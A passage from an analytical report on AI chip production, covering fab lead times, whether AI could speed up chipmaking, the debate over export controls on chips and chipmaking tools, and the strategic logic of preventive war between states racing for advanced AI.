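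These dates are extrapolations that assume both companies keep up their pace. Nvidia may not be able to, since ASML's machines will limit how many leading-edge wafers TSMC can make. If Nvidia's output stopped growing in 2028, Huawei would reach 12 to 18 percent of it by 2030. But Huawei's growth would be even harder to sustain without EUV or successful stacking, because the extra memory would go to processors that barely improve. Huawei could catch up within a decade, but only if Epoch's optimistic case comes true and progress continues for several years afterwards.

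A Chinese EUV machine making chips for sale in a working fab, at a normal yield and before 2030, would be strong evidence that China is catching up, but another prototype would not be. Another SMIC fab or a larger CXMT order won't settle the disagreement either, because Epoch's forecast already includes rapid expansion by both companies.

Huawei's output in 2028 will offer an earlier test, as long as the count excludes chips with foreign dies or memory. Epoch expects Nvidia to produce more than 20 times as much computing power that year as Huawei does with Chinese memory, even at the extremes of its ranges. If Huawei passes 5 percent of Nvidia's output using only Chinese parts, Epoch will have underestimated how much China can do without EUV. If Huawei is still near 1 percent, catching up by the mid-2030s would require much faster growth than it has yet achieved with Chinese factories.

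## Whether slow factories delay AI, and whether AI could speed up factories

The inequality B + R + I < T compares the time needed to build, ramp and use new chip capacity with the AI timeline, T, but leaves out how each can affect the other. If AI companies need more chips than existing fabs can make, slow construction lengthens T. If AI takes over engineering work, it may shorten B and R.

### A year of delay for each tenfold increase

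In *Compute scaling will slow down due to increasing lead times*, an article for Epoch AI, Second and Ho (2025) predicted that the growth of AI companies' compute would soon slow because larger purchases depend on slower suppliers. A company can rent a thousand processors within days, but hundreds of thousands may require a new data centre, and tens of millions may require new fabs.

| What the company needs | Value of its compute | Lead time |
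|---|---|---|
| Rented processors | Under $30 million | Almost none |
| Its own processors | $30 million to $1 billion | Half a year |
| A new data centre | About $3 billion | 1–2 years |
| A very large data centre or a power plant | $10–30 billion | 2–3 years |
| A major upgrade of an existing fab | About $30 billion | 2 years |
| A new leading-edge fab | About $300 billion | 4–5 years |

The lead time rises from almost nothing at $30 million to between four and five years at $300 billion, or roughly a year for each of the four tenfold increases.

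The figure for a new fab agrees with TSMC's experience in Arizona, where 53 to 55 months passed between the announcement and volume production. The two-year figure for an upgrade now looks optimistic. Second and Ho assumed that new machines would arrive after 12 to 18 months, but by July 2026 ASML had sold nearly all the EUV machines it planned to make in 2027.

They estimated that OpenAI had over $15 billion worth of compute and that this was growing by a factor of 2.2 each year. A trillion dollars' worth is about 67 times as much. Reaching it at that rate would take log 67 / log 2.2, or about 5.3 years, which puts a trillion-dollar cluster around 2030. With longer lead times, they expect it around 2035.

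An extra year of lead time per tenfold increase doesn't fully explain that five-year delay. A 67-fold increase is about 1.8 tenfold increases, so it adds about 1.8 years and moves the cluster only to about 2032. Second and Ho get a later date because they let the delays accumulate. For example, OpenAI could expand to $150 billion first and order the rest only once those chips are in use. Interpolating between the table's rows gives about four years for the first step and about five for the second, so the cluster would be ready in 2034. The forecast therefore depends heavily on whether companies wait for one expansion to finish before they order the next.

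### Why investors might wait

Second and Ho expect investors to wait because nobody knows how much a much larger AI system will earn. Elon Musk's company xAI needed nearly $10 billion of hardware for the second phase of its Colossus data centre. A thousand times as much compute would cost at least $10 trillion, and a company that overestimated its earnings could lose most of that. Investors would rather pay for a tenfold increase, see what the products earn, and then decide about the next one. As lead times grow, they have to wait longer to find out. When Sam Altman tried to raise $7 trillion for chips and data centres in early 2024, investors and chipmakers reacted with disbelief.

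The article also gives reasons why the effect might be smaller. Investors could order earlier if better tests showed a model's value before it went on sale. Some projects also go much faster than usual. xAI built the first phase of Colossus in 122 days, while such a data centre typically takes one to two years. In one passage, Second and Ho estimate the extra lead time per tenfold increase at eight months instead of a year, and say four months is also plausible. With four months and overlapping orders, the trillion-dollar cluster would arrive only about seven months late.

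The forecast covers all of a company's compute, including what it uses to serve customers. If a company gave training a larger share, its training runs could keep growing fivefold a year for another year or two after growth in its total compute began to slow.

### What happened in 2026

OpenAI has not slowed so far. Its computing power rose about 17-fold between the end of 2023 and the end of 2025, according to Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026). For 2026, OpenAI has committed about $50 billion to compute, roughly three times its 2025 budget. Its spending has accelerated, and is a fairer comparison with Second and Ho's figure of 2.2 than its computing power is.

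Building large data centres hasn't held companies back much either. Epoch AI finds that the computing power of the largest single site has doubled every seven months since August 2024, or more than tripled each year. Builders open these sites in stages, so the first buildings can run AI while crews are still working on the others.

OpenAI could grow this fast without new fabs because it was taking a larger share of the world's chips. Its computing power roughly quadrupled in 2025, while the world's stock of AI compute tripled. Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026) estimates that OpenAI and Anthropic together used only 15 to 20 percent of the AI compute in operation at the end of 2025. Much of the rest served other cloud customers or ran the systems that choose posts and advertisements on social media.

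Two companies can't keep quadrupling their compute each year for long if total compute only triples. If they together start with 20 percent of the total, their share grows by a third each year, reaching 40 percent after about two and a half years and 80 percent after about five. From then on, they can grow only about as fast as chip production.

Growth in world production is already slower than in 2023. The computing power of newly sold AI chips grew about sixfold that year and has grown about 2.5-fold a year since 2024, according to Epoch AI. The data suggest a further slowdown, but it isn't statistically significant and may be a lull before Nvidia begins selling Rubin. Epoch AI's *Data Insights* puts the growth of compute capacity at 2.6-fold in the year to November 2026. This is still very fast, but Epoch AI's *Our latest work* reported that demand for AI output appeared to be growing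 much faster than the capacity to produce it. By May, rental prices for AI processors had risen about 30 percent during the year.

The largest technology companies have kept spending too. Fitzgerald (2026) calculates in *Follow the CAPEX* that Amazon, Google, Microsoft and Meta invested over $210 billion in the third quarter of 2026, 84 percent more than a year earlier. Microsoft cut its planned investment for the year by $5 billion, but only because suppliers delivered capacity late.

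Their investors are less comfortable. Amazon, Google's parent Alphabet and Meta together had $36.4 billion of cash left after investment in the third quarter of 2025, but were $45.2 billion short a year later. The four companies lost almost $900 billion of market value after their latest results, according to Finance.ua's *Техногіганти втратили $900 млрд капіталізації через ШІ*, which cites the Financial Times. Slower growth in Google's search business and a weak holiday forecast from Amazon also contributed.

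For now, the companies are borrowing instead of waiting. Amazon, Alphabet, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle issued $218 billion of bonds in the first nine months of 2026, according to LaC News24's *Big tech, utili record ma Wall Street trema*. Bank of America expects the largest cloud companies to invest up to $1.16 trillion in 2027. The doubts that Second and Ho described have affected share prices but haven't yet changed the companies' plans, so the 2026 figures are evidence against the timing of Second and Ho's forecast. They don't refute the idea behind it, because building new fabs, the slowest stage in the table, will matter most when AI companies can no longer take chips from other customers.

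Two other forecasts put the slowdown near the end of the decade. Epoch AI calculates that once the leading companies use most of the world's AI compute, quadrupling that compute each year would require investment to more than double annually. Investment is already approaching $1 trillion a year, almost 1 percent of world output, so it could grow that fast only if AI greatly accelerated economic growth. *Slowdown After 2028* expects training compute to grow three to four times more slowly after 2027–2029. At that pace, repeating the growth of the six years after ChatGPT's release would take another 20 to 25 years.

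Slow factories are therefore unlikely to delay a Superhuman AI Researcher that would otherwise arrive in 2027, since its developers will use chips that are already installed or on order. But slow factories could delay milestones expected in the 2030s by years. If AI misses the early dates, T may grow longer partly because chips are scarce, which would give new fabs more time to contribute chips. Progress would continue in the meantime, because even constant spending adds chips every year, and companies can improve their software on the chips they have.

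### What faster office work can and can't shorten

If AI could do all digital office work at ten times human speed, it could design a fab, plan its construction, write training courses for technicians and analyse defects. But completing the fab would still take much of the time it takes now.

**Lithography machines** would still need mirrors that specialists grind and coat, and months of assembly and testing. AI could improve planning at ASML and its suppliers, but they would also have to expand their workshops. ASML is considering an output of roughly 110 EUV machines for 2028. If its output instead rose from 65 to 200 a year within two years, that would suggest organisation had been a bigger obstacle than physical work.

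**Yield** improves only through experiments on real wafers. A change in one step can cause a defect hundreds of steps later, and some faults appear only when the fab runs at high volume. Engineers can't yet simulate all these interactions, and sensors may not record the measurement that would explain a defect. If a test wafer spends three months in the fab and engineers need another month to analyse it, an AI that did the analysis instantly would cut each round from four months to three.

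**Construction and testing** also have minimum times. Concrete takes about a month to reach its design strength, and bad weather stops outdoor work. Some faults in new equipment show up only after weeks or months of running.

This rough calculation uses the American figures from earlier. A US fab takes about 38 months from permits and design to its first wafers, including about eight months before construction. The ramp adds 12 to 24 months. The assumptions are that the building is ready for machines 18 months after construction starts, that installing and qualifying them takes another 12, and that AI removes all eight months of design, planning and permits. The last assumption is generous because a permit office may work at its own pace. The table counts months from the decision to build.

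| | Without AI | With AI, machines by month 18 | With AI, machines in month 24 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Construction starts | 8 | 0 | 0 |
| Building ready for machines | 26 | 18 | 18 |
| Installation starts | 26 | 18 | 24 |
| First wafers | 38 | 30 | 36 |
| Full output | 50–62 | 42–54 | 48–60 |

If ASML's machines arrive in time, AI saves eight months, or 13 to 16 percent of the total. If they take 24 months to arrive, AI saves only two months, because the faster design means the building is ready before the machines arrive. Without AI, the same 24-month wait delays nothing, because the building isn't ready until month 26. Instant defect analysis might also shorten the ramp by a quarter, saving another three to six months.

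AI would increase total production only modestly at first. If it raised the growth rate of leading-edge capacity by 20 to 30 percent, growth of 14 percent a year would become 17 to 18 percent. After three years, the industry would have 8 to 11 percent more capacity than it would without AI. These growth rates are guesses.

The time savings would also come late. If AI that does all office work arrives at the start of 2030, a fab that a company decides to build that day would reach full output in mid-2033 at the earliest, or a few months sooner with instant defect analysis. Its chips could affect only what happens after that AI arrives, such as how many copies of it a country can run. Weaker AI could save some time before 2030, but less than in this example.

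### Better chips from the same factories

AI could avoid much of this delay by improving the chips instead of building more fabs. *Three Types of Intelligence Explosion* (Davidson, Hadshar and MacAskill, 2025) describes three feedback loops, in which AI improves software, chip technology or chip production, which makes AI more capable. The chip technology loop covers all the research at companies such as Nvidia, TSMC and ASML. The paper also estimates how likely each loop is to make AI progress keep accelerating on its own.

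| What AI improves | Main delay | Chance of acceleration from this loop alone |
|---|---|---|
| Software | About three months to train a new model | 50 percent |
| Chip technology | Months to change the fabs, and many more to make the chips | 65 percent |
| Chip production | Years to build new fabs | 80 percent |

They call these numbers very rough, and leave out regulation and conflict. They put the chance of acceleration at about 90 percent if all three loops operate together.

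Whether a loop accelerates depends on how much each round of research achieves. Suppose each doubling of cumulative chip research doubles chip performance twice, and AI's research effort grows in step with performance. Each doubling of performance then takes about 30 percent less time than the one before. If a doubling of research brings only half a doubling of performance, each performance doubling takes twice as long as the last. According to Davidson and colleagues, each doubling of cumulative spending on chip research has historically yielded roughly five doublings of computing power per dollar. They expect a smaller gain, though still more than one doubling, from AI that does only the office work, because the historical figure also includes laboratories and equipment.

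A fab can start making a new chip design within weeks. Replacing the chips already in data centres takes longer, but still much less time than building a fab. Nvidia's revenue from AI chips has doubled about every 12 months, so making as many new chips as already exist takes roughly a year. Davidson and colleagues think chips could become about 100 times better within the current technology. Even a small part of that improvement would outweigh the 8 to 11 percent of extra capacity in the calculation above. Nvidia's recent gains in running large models, which came mostly from connections and software, make some of this improvement plausible.

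Some chip research has longer delays. A better EUV machine helps only after ASML has built it and a chipmaker has installed it. But Davidson and colleagues argue that AI will speed up the quickest parts of the chain first, and that the resulting progress will help engineers shorten the others.

### Robots that build factories

The chip production loop needs robots as well as office workers. Davidson and colleagues think this loop is the most likely to accelerate, because twice as many robots can build twice as many new ones, and better robot designs add to that. They also expect it to start last. It requires AI to do a very wide range of physical work, from mining to assembling machines, and robotics has advanced more slowly than software.

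*AGI Will Set Off an Industrial Explosion* (Binder, 2026) estimates how quickly an economy could grow if robots did all the work and most of the output went into more machines, materials and factories. Binder, a researcher at the grant-maker Coefficient Giving, uses US government tables of what 402 industries buy from one another. He calculates that production would double about every year with the methods of 2017, or in well under two years after allowing for construction delays. If the economy reinvested only half its output, production would double every 20 months.

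The first few years would be much slower, because the necessary robots and automated factories don't exist yet. Companies would compete for machine tools and construction workers, and prices of physical goods would rise. Binder expects electricity generation to take about four years to double and another two to double again. A chip company trying to build a fab at the start of this boom might find machines and workers harder to get than now.

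Binder answers the objection that some jobs will be hard to automate. If people still have to do one task in 20, workers from the other 19 can move to it, and production can grow 20-fold before labour runs short. This works better for tasks many people can learn than for polishing EUV mirrors, a skill only a few specialists have. Even a division into 402 industries is too coarse to show a bottleneck at a single supplier. His estimate is therefore better evidence about industry as a whole than about the first new fabs.

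Robots would add little inside a fab at first. Automated systems already move and process the wafers, and people mainly maintain and repair the machines. A robot that fitted the wrong seal could ruin expensive wafers, so a chipmaker would test it for months before relying on it. Robots could help more with construction, where they could do the installation work that delayed TSMC in Phoenix and keep working at night. If they made it possible to build an American fab as fast as Exyte's Taiwanese example, they would save about 18 months, more than twice what removing design and planning would save. Going faster still would require quicker machine deliveries and a shorter production ramp.

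The modest gains of the first three years don't rule out much faster growth later. AI could change chip production within a few years of its arrival only if it found ways around the physical limits, for example by simulating a manufacturing process well enough to replace most test wafers. If it can't, the large increase won't come until robots, and the factories that build them, are in place.

The three loops would favour different countries. If software alone is enough, Davidson and colleagues expect the owners of existing AI chips and the best algorithms, probably in the United States, to gain most. Progress through chip technology would also give influence to Taiwan, South Korea, Japan and the Netherlands, whose companies make the chips and machines. Growth through new factories could favour China and the Gulf states, which can expand industry quickly. Binder notes that in an economy that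 doubles every year, a country with a two-year head start produces four times as much as its rival.

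## The dispute over whether chip policy can take effect in time

Governments can influence which countries have AI chips by subsidising fabs and by restricting exports of finished AI chips (chip controls) and chipmaking machines (tool controls). In 2025 David Manheim, who writes on AI policy, argued in an online debate that much of this effort would be wasted whether advanced AI came soon or late. Peter Wildeford and Erich Grunewald, who have both studied export controls, disagreed, and Manheim gave up part of his argument.

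### Manheim's case against chip policy

Manheim used "timelines" to mean the time until takeoff, when AI progress accelerates sharply. He wrote that if takeoff comes within a few years, the location of the chips is already settled, because policies on fabs and power plants take effect over a decade and can change little before 2028.

He thought that if AI progress is gradual, it would matter little who makes the chips. If AI adds 1 to 5 percentage points to yearly economic growth by 2030, he expected it to spread around the world long before differences in growth gave any country a decisive lead. The countries that used AI best would gain most. A Chinese manufacturer that automated its factories with American AI agents would benefit even if it owned none of the chips they ran on.

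He also doubted that export controls could work. Chips tend to go where they earn the most money, and he compared a ban on selling them to a large tax, which raises the price without stopping the trade. Cheap electricity would make China even more attractive, because a chip that uses four times as much energy for the same work costs no more to run where electricity is a quarter of the price.

The point about electricity is weak, because electricity is a small part of what AI costs. Patel estimates that a gigawatt of data centre costs about $50 billion. At an assumed 8 cents a kilowatt-hour, the electricity to run it non-stop for five years costs about $3.5 billion, or 7 percent as much. Even free electricity would save far too little to pay for the extra chips and buildings that a less efficient design needs.

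His argument about use is stronger. Astral Codex Ten's *Why AI Safety Won't Make America Lose The Race With China* describes a similar Chinese strategy. China expects to take about ten years to catch up in chips. Until then, it accepts models one or two years behind America's and tries to put them into robots, drones and factories faster than America does. Even Anthropic's *2028* (2026), a policy paper that calls for stricter controls, warns that China could make up for weaker models by adopting them more quickly.

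### What Wildeford and Grunewald replied

Wildeford objected to dividing timelines into short and long. He thought China could probably catch up substantially in chip manufacturing after 2035, but was much less likely to do so earlier. That leaves a decade in which controls could matter a great deal. He argued that a two-to-three-year lead in compute during that decade could be decisive, because AI may speed up AI research. Even if it doesn't, better AI would help its owner design better chips, software and cooling.

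He also thought Manheim was wrong to separate owning chips from using AI. With ten times as much compute as China, the United States could run ten times as many AI agents, even if the two countries' models were equally good. Controls could achieve this without stopping every sale. Sanctions on Russian oil, for example, did not stop Russia's exports in 2024 and 2025, but Russia had to sell at about $15 to $20 a barrel below the international price. Wildeford considered chips much easier to control than oil because so few companies can make them.

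Grunewald expected chip controls to affect AI after roughly one to two years, because a company needs 6 to 12 months to buy and install chips and another 6 to 18 to train a model on them. Controls on chipmaking tools take longer. SMIC lost access to EUV machines in 2019, and he thought the effect on its chips was apparent by 2023. He estimated that new tool controls adopted in 2025 would reduce chip production from the late 2020s and affect AI from about 2030.

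Manheim had also assumed that Chinese companies could rent the chips they couldn't buy. Grunewald answered that large AI developers want long-term control over their machines, and that the United States could cut off most large-scale renting. In a conflict over AI, a government could also seize the data centres on its territory.

Manheim accepted much of this, including the dates. He also came to think that where chips are made matters more than he had assumed, because a buyer can't reliably check a finished chip for hidden weaknesses. He concluded that chip export controls probably matter, but remained unconvinced that policies on chip production would.

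He still thought that anyone who expects takeoff by 2029 or 2030 has little reason to care about tool controls that start to work in 2030. He also argued that if takeoff is very close, the most important task is for countries to cooperate to keep AI under control, and that a fight over hardware makes this cooperation harder.

The objection about dates has become stronger since 2025. Grunewald's example of an early forecast was Kokotajlo's median date for a superhuman coder, then 2029. The AI Futures Project now expects a Superhuman AI Researcher, a more demanding milestone, in 2027.

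### The total delay for a decision made in December 2026

For a new fab, the table adds the building and ramping time from Wei's rule to Grunewald's one to two years for installing the chips and training a model on them. The total delay, B + R + I, is four to seven years.

Re-equipping an existing fab is faster than building a new one. The table allows one to two years until the first wafers, but one year is realistic only for a company that already has the machines or a place in ASML's queue. It allows another six months to a year for the ramp, because the staff already know the plant. A chip sale requires neither the wait for first wafers nor the ramp.

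| Decision in December 2026 | Build (B) | Ramp (R) | Turn chips into AI (I) | Total delay | Affects AI from |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| New fab | 2–3 years | 1–2 years | 1–2 years | 4–7 years | End of 2030 to end of 2033 |
| Re-equipped fab | 1–2 years | 0.5–1 year | 1–2 years | 2.5–5 years | Mid-2029 to end of 2031 |
| Chip sale | 0 | 0 | 1–2 years | 1–2 years | End of 2027 to end of 2028 |

Grunewald's dates imply a delay of about five years for tool controls, so a restriction adopted in December 2026 would begin to affect Chinese AI around the end of 2031.

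If a Superhuman AI Researcher arrives in 2027, both kinds of fab would come far too late. Even a chip sale would help train new models only at the very end of that year. The buyer could use the chips sooner, after 6 to 12 months, to run existing models for research.

The choice of policy matters more if general AI arrives in October 2032, Metaculus' median forecast. The chip sale and the re-equipped fab would both affect AI before then, though the re-equipped fab, which is slower, would do so only ten months before. A new fab could take effect almost two years before that date or more than a year after it.

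If the late forecasts are right, all three would be in time. A country could build three successive generations of fabs by 2047, the superforecasters' median year, even if each generation took the full seven years.

The range for a new fab applies to an experienced company building in a familiar place. If a project began in December 2026 and took four and a half years to build, as TSMC's first Arizona fab did, with the same ramp and deployment times, it would start to affect AI between mid-2033 and mid-2035. Even the earliest of these dates is after Metaculus' median.

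### Why the newest chips matter most

A measure that works late can still have a large effect if most of the chips in use are new. Suppose yearly output has grown at a steady rate g for many years and no chips have gone out of use. If this year's output is F, last year's was F/(1 + g), the year before that F/(1 + g)², and so on. The whole series adds up to F(1 + g)/g. The chips older than n years form the same series divided by (1 + g)ⁿ, so the share of the stock made in the last n years is

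1 − (1 + g)⁻ⁿ.

The table gives this share at three rates of growth, where 100 percent means that output doubles every year.

| Yearly growth in output | Last year | Last two years | Last three years |
|---|---|---|---|
| 25 percent | 20 percent | 36 percent | 49 percent |
| 100 percent | 50 percent | 75 percent | 88 percent |
| 150 percent | 60 percent | 84 percent | 94 percent |

The bottom row matches the recent 2.5-fold yearly growth that Epoch AI found for newly sold AI chips. The top row shows what would happen if output grew only as fast as the number of EUV machines under ASML's current plan. Actual growth should be faster than this because chips keep improving.

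If chip output doubles every year, a country that has 10 percent of the world's AI chips and receives no more would have 5 percent after a year and 2.5 percent after two. A country that starts with none and obtains 30 percent of new output would have 22.5 percent of the world's chips after two years. Chip controls can therefore change the balance quickly, and lifting them can change it just as quickly. If a government lifted its controls two years before advanced AI arrived, three-quarters of the chips in use when it arrived would have been made in those two years.

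A new fab benefits less from this than a chip sale does, because the fab will reach full output in the 2030s, when growth may have slowed. At 25 percent annual growth, the world needs about three years to make half of the stock, so a latecomer would have to keep a large share of production for much longer.

### How much time a lead in chips is worth

ChinaTalk's October 2026 interview *The Lithography Lever* puts the American total at more than 30 million H100 equivalents, over ten times Zakaria's full count for China.

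American companies' large lead in compute has produced a much smaller lead in AI models. Leading American AI companies have about 16 times as much compute as their Chinese competitors, according to ChinaTalk's *If US AI slows down, what happens to Chinese AI?*. The Institute for Progress estimates from past progress that this should put American models about 13 months ahead. But Chinese companies make up about half of that gap through distillation, in which a developer trains its model on the answers of a better one. That leaves a lead of six or seven months, which agrees with direct comparisons. 80,000 Hours' *China’s AI runs on American chips* puts the lag at six and a half months. ChinaTalk adds about two months because American companies often use their best models internally before releasing them.

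A factor of sixteen is four doublings, so these figures imply that each doubling of the American compute advantage adds roughly three and a quarter months to the lead. Halving Chinese companies' compute would add that much, and cutting it to a quarter would add about six and a half months. Stopping distillation completely would also add about six and a half months.

Blocking distillation would also be quicker, since it requires no change in who has chips, but it may be hard. According to ChinaTalk, Anthropic says its safeguards have reduced the data that distillers collect by 90 to 99 percent, but it still expects attackers to find ways around them. A company can hide a model's reasoning, but a customer who uses the model to write software still has to receive the code.

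Astral Codex Ten equates a tenfold compute advantage with one to two years, compared with about 11 months at ChinaTalk's rate. Wildeford's two to three years refer instead to the lead in compute itself. If computing capacity grows 2.6-fold a year, as Epoch AI estimates, a 16-fold advantage equals almost three years of growth. The lead in models is shorter, partly because software also improves, so a competitor can reach last year's level with fewer chips.

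All of these conversions are based on past progress. If AI takes over AI research, the company with the most chips can run the most automated researchers, and each month of lead may matter more than it did in the past.

### Controls if advanced AI arrives before 2030

Anthropic's paper argues for acting at once. The company expects "transformative" AI, which it describes as a country of geniuses in a data centre, by 2028. In its first scenario for that year, the United States has tightened controls, stopped much of the smuggling and distillation, and gained a 12-to-24-month lead. In the second, it has done none of this, and Chinese models are only a few months behind. Anthropic fears that China's government would use near-equal AI for repression, cyberattacks and military power. It also argues that a close race would push companies on both sides to release models before testing them properly.

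Anthropic has an interest in the policies it recommends because they would deny its Chinese competitors access to American chips and to Anthropic's models. ChinAI's *Anthropic’s Dogma on US-China AI Competition* accuses the company of treating its beliefs about China like religious doctrine and ignoring contrary evidence.

The paper's dates are compatible with the total delay, at least for chips. Restrictions adopted in May 2026, when Anthropic published it, could have affected Chinese models from mid-2027. Those adopted in December could do so between the end of 2027 and the end of 2028. Anthropic also calls for tighter tool controls, but new controls would take effect too late for the paper's 2028 scenario.

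The promised lead is harder to support. Anthropic cites an estimate that stronger restrictions would give the United States about 11 times as much compute as China. At three and a quarter months per doubling, that amounts to a lead of about 11 months, and only if distillation also stops. A 24-month lead would require nearly 170 times as much compute. Anthropic expects the country with more chips to extend its lead by using AI-assisted research to develop better algorithms. That could happen by 2028, but the upper half of Anthropic's range for the lead depends on it happening.

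Manheim's worry about cooperation is the main argument against controls on this timeline. Anthropic argues the opposite, that China will engage more productively on safety if the United States is well ahead. There is little evidence so far for either view. In September the White House took steps toward an incident-reporting hotline with China while export controls remained in force, so controls don't rule out all cooperation. But a hotline would require much less of either government than an agreement to limit AI development.

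It is also unclear how strictly Washington will enforce its chip controls. Rhodium Group's *Recursive Self-Denial* (December 2026) says Washington could bargain over them with China or enforce them firmly, and that something in between is most likely. If advanced AI arrives early, one year of bargaining could use up most of the period in which the controls can work.

### Controls if it arrives in the 2030s or later

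With more time, tool controls become the stronger measure. China still imports many immersion DUV machines, the advanced kind that SMIC uses for multi-patterning. It bought about 90 a year in 2024 and 2025, nearly two-thirds of ASML's exports of them. Nick Brown of the Center for Technology and Statecraft wants to cut off these imports. In *The Lithography Lever*, he discusses his projection that China could approach or even match American AI chip production within a decade if they continue. According to ChinaTalk's *The Case for DUV Controls*, the centre projects that ending tool exports now could leave China making roughly one-hundredth as many AI chips as the United States by the mid-2030s.

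Epoch AI expects a gap of about a hundredfold between Nvidia and Huawei in 2028, so a ban would roughly preserve that gap, while continued imports would let China narrow it. At the rate used above, a hundredfold advantage amounts to about 22 months. The centre's founder, Saif Khan, helped write the existing controls while in government, so he too has a position to defend.

The projection depends on how soon China can make its own immersion machines. Manheim was optimistic about this, citing work at SMEE. Grunewald answered that SMEE, after 23 years, had almost no market share and still hadn't produced an immersion machine, let alone an EUV one. He thought a company connected with SiCarrier was more likely to make China's first immersion machine. If that happens around 2030, a ban would become much less effective before the mid-2030s. Machines China has already imported would also keep working,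 so the MATCH Act, a bill in Congress, would restrict servicing as well as sales. American allies would have to join for it to succeed.

Controls may also push China to become self-reliant sooner. Manheim argued that a lasting embargo gives the Chinese government more reason to subsidise chipmaking, and that the government can invest for longer than Western companies can. Grunewald pointed out that China was expected to spend $38 billion on chipmaking equipment in 2025, compared with about $70 billion in the United States, Taiwan, South Korea and Japan combined. Manheim replied that this gap could change over a decade.

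Anthropic answers that China launched its large chip programmes years before the controls and still hasn't caught up. It cites an analysis in which Huawei's output falls from 4 percent of Nvidia's in 2026 to 2 percent in 2027. It also quotes an executive at a Chinese cloud company who dismissed the idea that importing American chips would slow self-sufficiency.

The earlier programmes show that China wanted its own chips anyway, but not how much faster it has moved since the controls began. Huawei's falling share is better evidence, because it shows that any acceleration has so far been too small to keep up with Nvidia. The executive's opinion is weaker evidence, because his company wants to buy the chips.

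The argument about self-reliance is also stronger against chip controls than against tool controls. Every Nvidia processor kept out of China leaves a customer for Huawei, which can use the revenue to pay for better designs and more production. Tool controls also create customers for Chinese toolmakers, but they deprive SMIC of machines that nobody in China can yet supply. Someone who expects advanced AI only around 2050 could therefore support selling chips to China while restricting tools. People who expect it soon usually reject that policy because it would strengthen Chinese AI within a year or two.

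Tool controls may also matter little by 2050, because they would have to hold for more than 20 years and Wildeford himself expected China to close much of the gap after 2035. Grunewald, however, thought that controls adopted now could still affect access to compute in the 2040s.

### How a slowdown would change the dates

In September 2026 Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called on the AI industry to slow down, though he doesn't want companies to stop training models. Amodei (2026) argues in *We Must Pace the Frontier* that an extra year or two before models reach critical capabilities would greatly reduce the risks if developers used it to make AI safer. He proposes placing independent evaluators inside AI companies, having democratic countries agree on limits to the pace of progress, and then seeking an agreement with China.

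If such a slowdown delayed the arrival of a Superhuman AI Researcher from 2027 to 2028 or 2029, chips sold in December 2026 could arrive in time. A re-equipped fab could barely be ready in time on its fastest schedule, but a new fab would still be at least a year late. A slowdown would make more difference to new fabs on a middle timeline. Two more years would move Metaculus' median to October 2034, when even the slowest new fab in the table would be ready.

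An AI slowdown would also give China's factories more time, so Amodei combines it with stricter export controls. Stan (2026) reports in *Beijing calls Amodei’s AI slowdown plan a Cold War script* that he wants Washington to keep both advanced AI chips and chipmaking tools from Chinese buyers, and to act against smuggling and remote access. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026), he again supports coordination with China on safety while "holding the line on export controls".

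The New Indian Express's *Who gets to set AI’s speed?* objects that Amodei is asking the United States to slow down and widen its lead at the same time. It cites a mathematical model of a two-country race from KU Leuven and the Future of Life Institute. In one outcome, the leader pauses and the laggard sprints to overtake it. According to the model, the laggard stops sprinting when it becomes more afraid of a catastrophe, but not when its chip supply is cut. Chip supply still affects how fast the laggard can sprint, though, and a slower sprint may leave the leader enough time.

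How much of its lead the United States would lose depends on how it slows down. ChinaTalk expects limits on compute or on automated research to reduce the lead but probably not eliminate it. By the earlier conversion of compute into time, American companies that gave up half their compute would lose about three months. Holding finished models back for longer might not reduce the lead at all, because Chinese companies would have to wait for new models to learn from. If distillation and similar methods save those companies six months, a six-month delay in American releases could cancel that benefit.

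These estimates assume that Chinese progress depends heavily on American models. If Chinese companies could keep up their present speed without those models, an American slowdown that set progress back a full year would erase the current American lead of seven to nine months. New tool controls couldn't prevent that, because they take about five years to affect AI. Chip controls might prevent it if the United States enforced them from the start of the slowdown.

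## Why a state that expects to fall behind might attack or sabotage first

If a government decides to build a fab today, the fab will take four to seven years to affect AI. A government that expects its rival to have decisive AI before then can't catch up by building fabs, and it may consider stopping the rival instead. It could corrupt the rival's models, attack its data centres or destroy the fabs that supply them.

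A state that attacks because it expects to fall behind is acting preventively, to stop its rival from becoming more powerful. A pre-emptive attack responds to an enemy attack that the attacker believes is imminent. Israel's 1981 bombing of Iraq's Osirak reactor was preventive, since Iraq had no nuclear weapons. A preventive attacker relies on a forecast, and forecasts of when advanced AI will arrive differ by more than 20 years.

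### The commitment problem

War destroys lives and wealth, so both sides should normally prefer a deal that reflects their chances of winning. In 1995 the political scientist James Fearon offered reasons why they sometimes fight anyway. One is that governments hide their strengths and bluff about their resolve, so they disagree about who would win. Another, the commitment problem, is that a rising state can promise to treat its rival fairly once it is stronger, but by then it will have the power to break its promise.

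Robert Powell worked out in 2006 when this problem leads to war. Let B be the value of everything in dispute. M_D and M_R are what the declining and the rising state can each expect from a war today, after subtracting its costs, and M_R′ is what the rising state can expect from a war next year. Next year it won't accept less than M_R′, so it can't credibly leave its rival more than B − M_R′. Ignoring any discount for waiting a year, the declining state does better by attacking now if M_D is larger than that, which is the same as

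M_R′ − M_R > B − M_D − M_R.

The left side is the shift in power, and the right side is the total losses both states would suffer from a war today. Preventive war is advantageous when the shift is larger than those losses.

Suppose the dispute is worth 100 points, the declining state has a 60 percent chance of winning today, and each side would lose 10 points by fighting. The declining state can then expect 50 points from war and the rising state 30, so war destroys 20. If the rising state's chance of winning goes from 40 to 55 percent next year, it gains 15 points, less than war would destroy. A deal is possible because it can still credibly leave its rival 55. If its chance goes to 80 percent instead, it gains 40 points and can credibly leave only 30, so the declining state does better by attacking today and expecting 50. This holds even if both governments know all these numbers. *Demonstrating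 Restraint* (Patell and Guest, 2026) cites Powell as the standard example of this point.

In practice, the declining state can't be sure the shift will come. Suppose it expects to keep 60 points if its rival's AI isn't decisive and 30 if it is. If the probability of decisive AI is q, waiting is worth 60 − 30q and attacking is worth 50. Attacking is the better choice only if q is above one third.

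### What nuclear weapons change

The United States and China both have nuclear weapons, so a war could destroy far more than 20 points. If each side lost 40, fighting today would destroy 80. Even if the rising state became certain to win a war next year, it would gain only 60 points, because it would still lose 40 to nuclear retaliation. The declining state would therefore have no reason to attack.

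That changes if AI also protects the rising state from retaliation. The rising state could then win next year without losses, a gain of 100 points, and its rival would again do better by attacking first. Strategists call a lead this large a decisive strategic advantage, meaning that no rival or group of rivals could resist its holder. Whether the theory predicts war between nuclear powers over AI therefore depends largely on whether AI can defeat a nuclear deterrent, or on whether leaders think it can.

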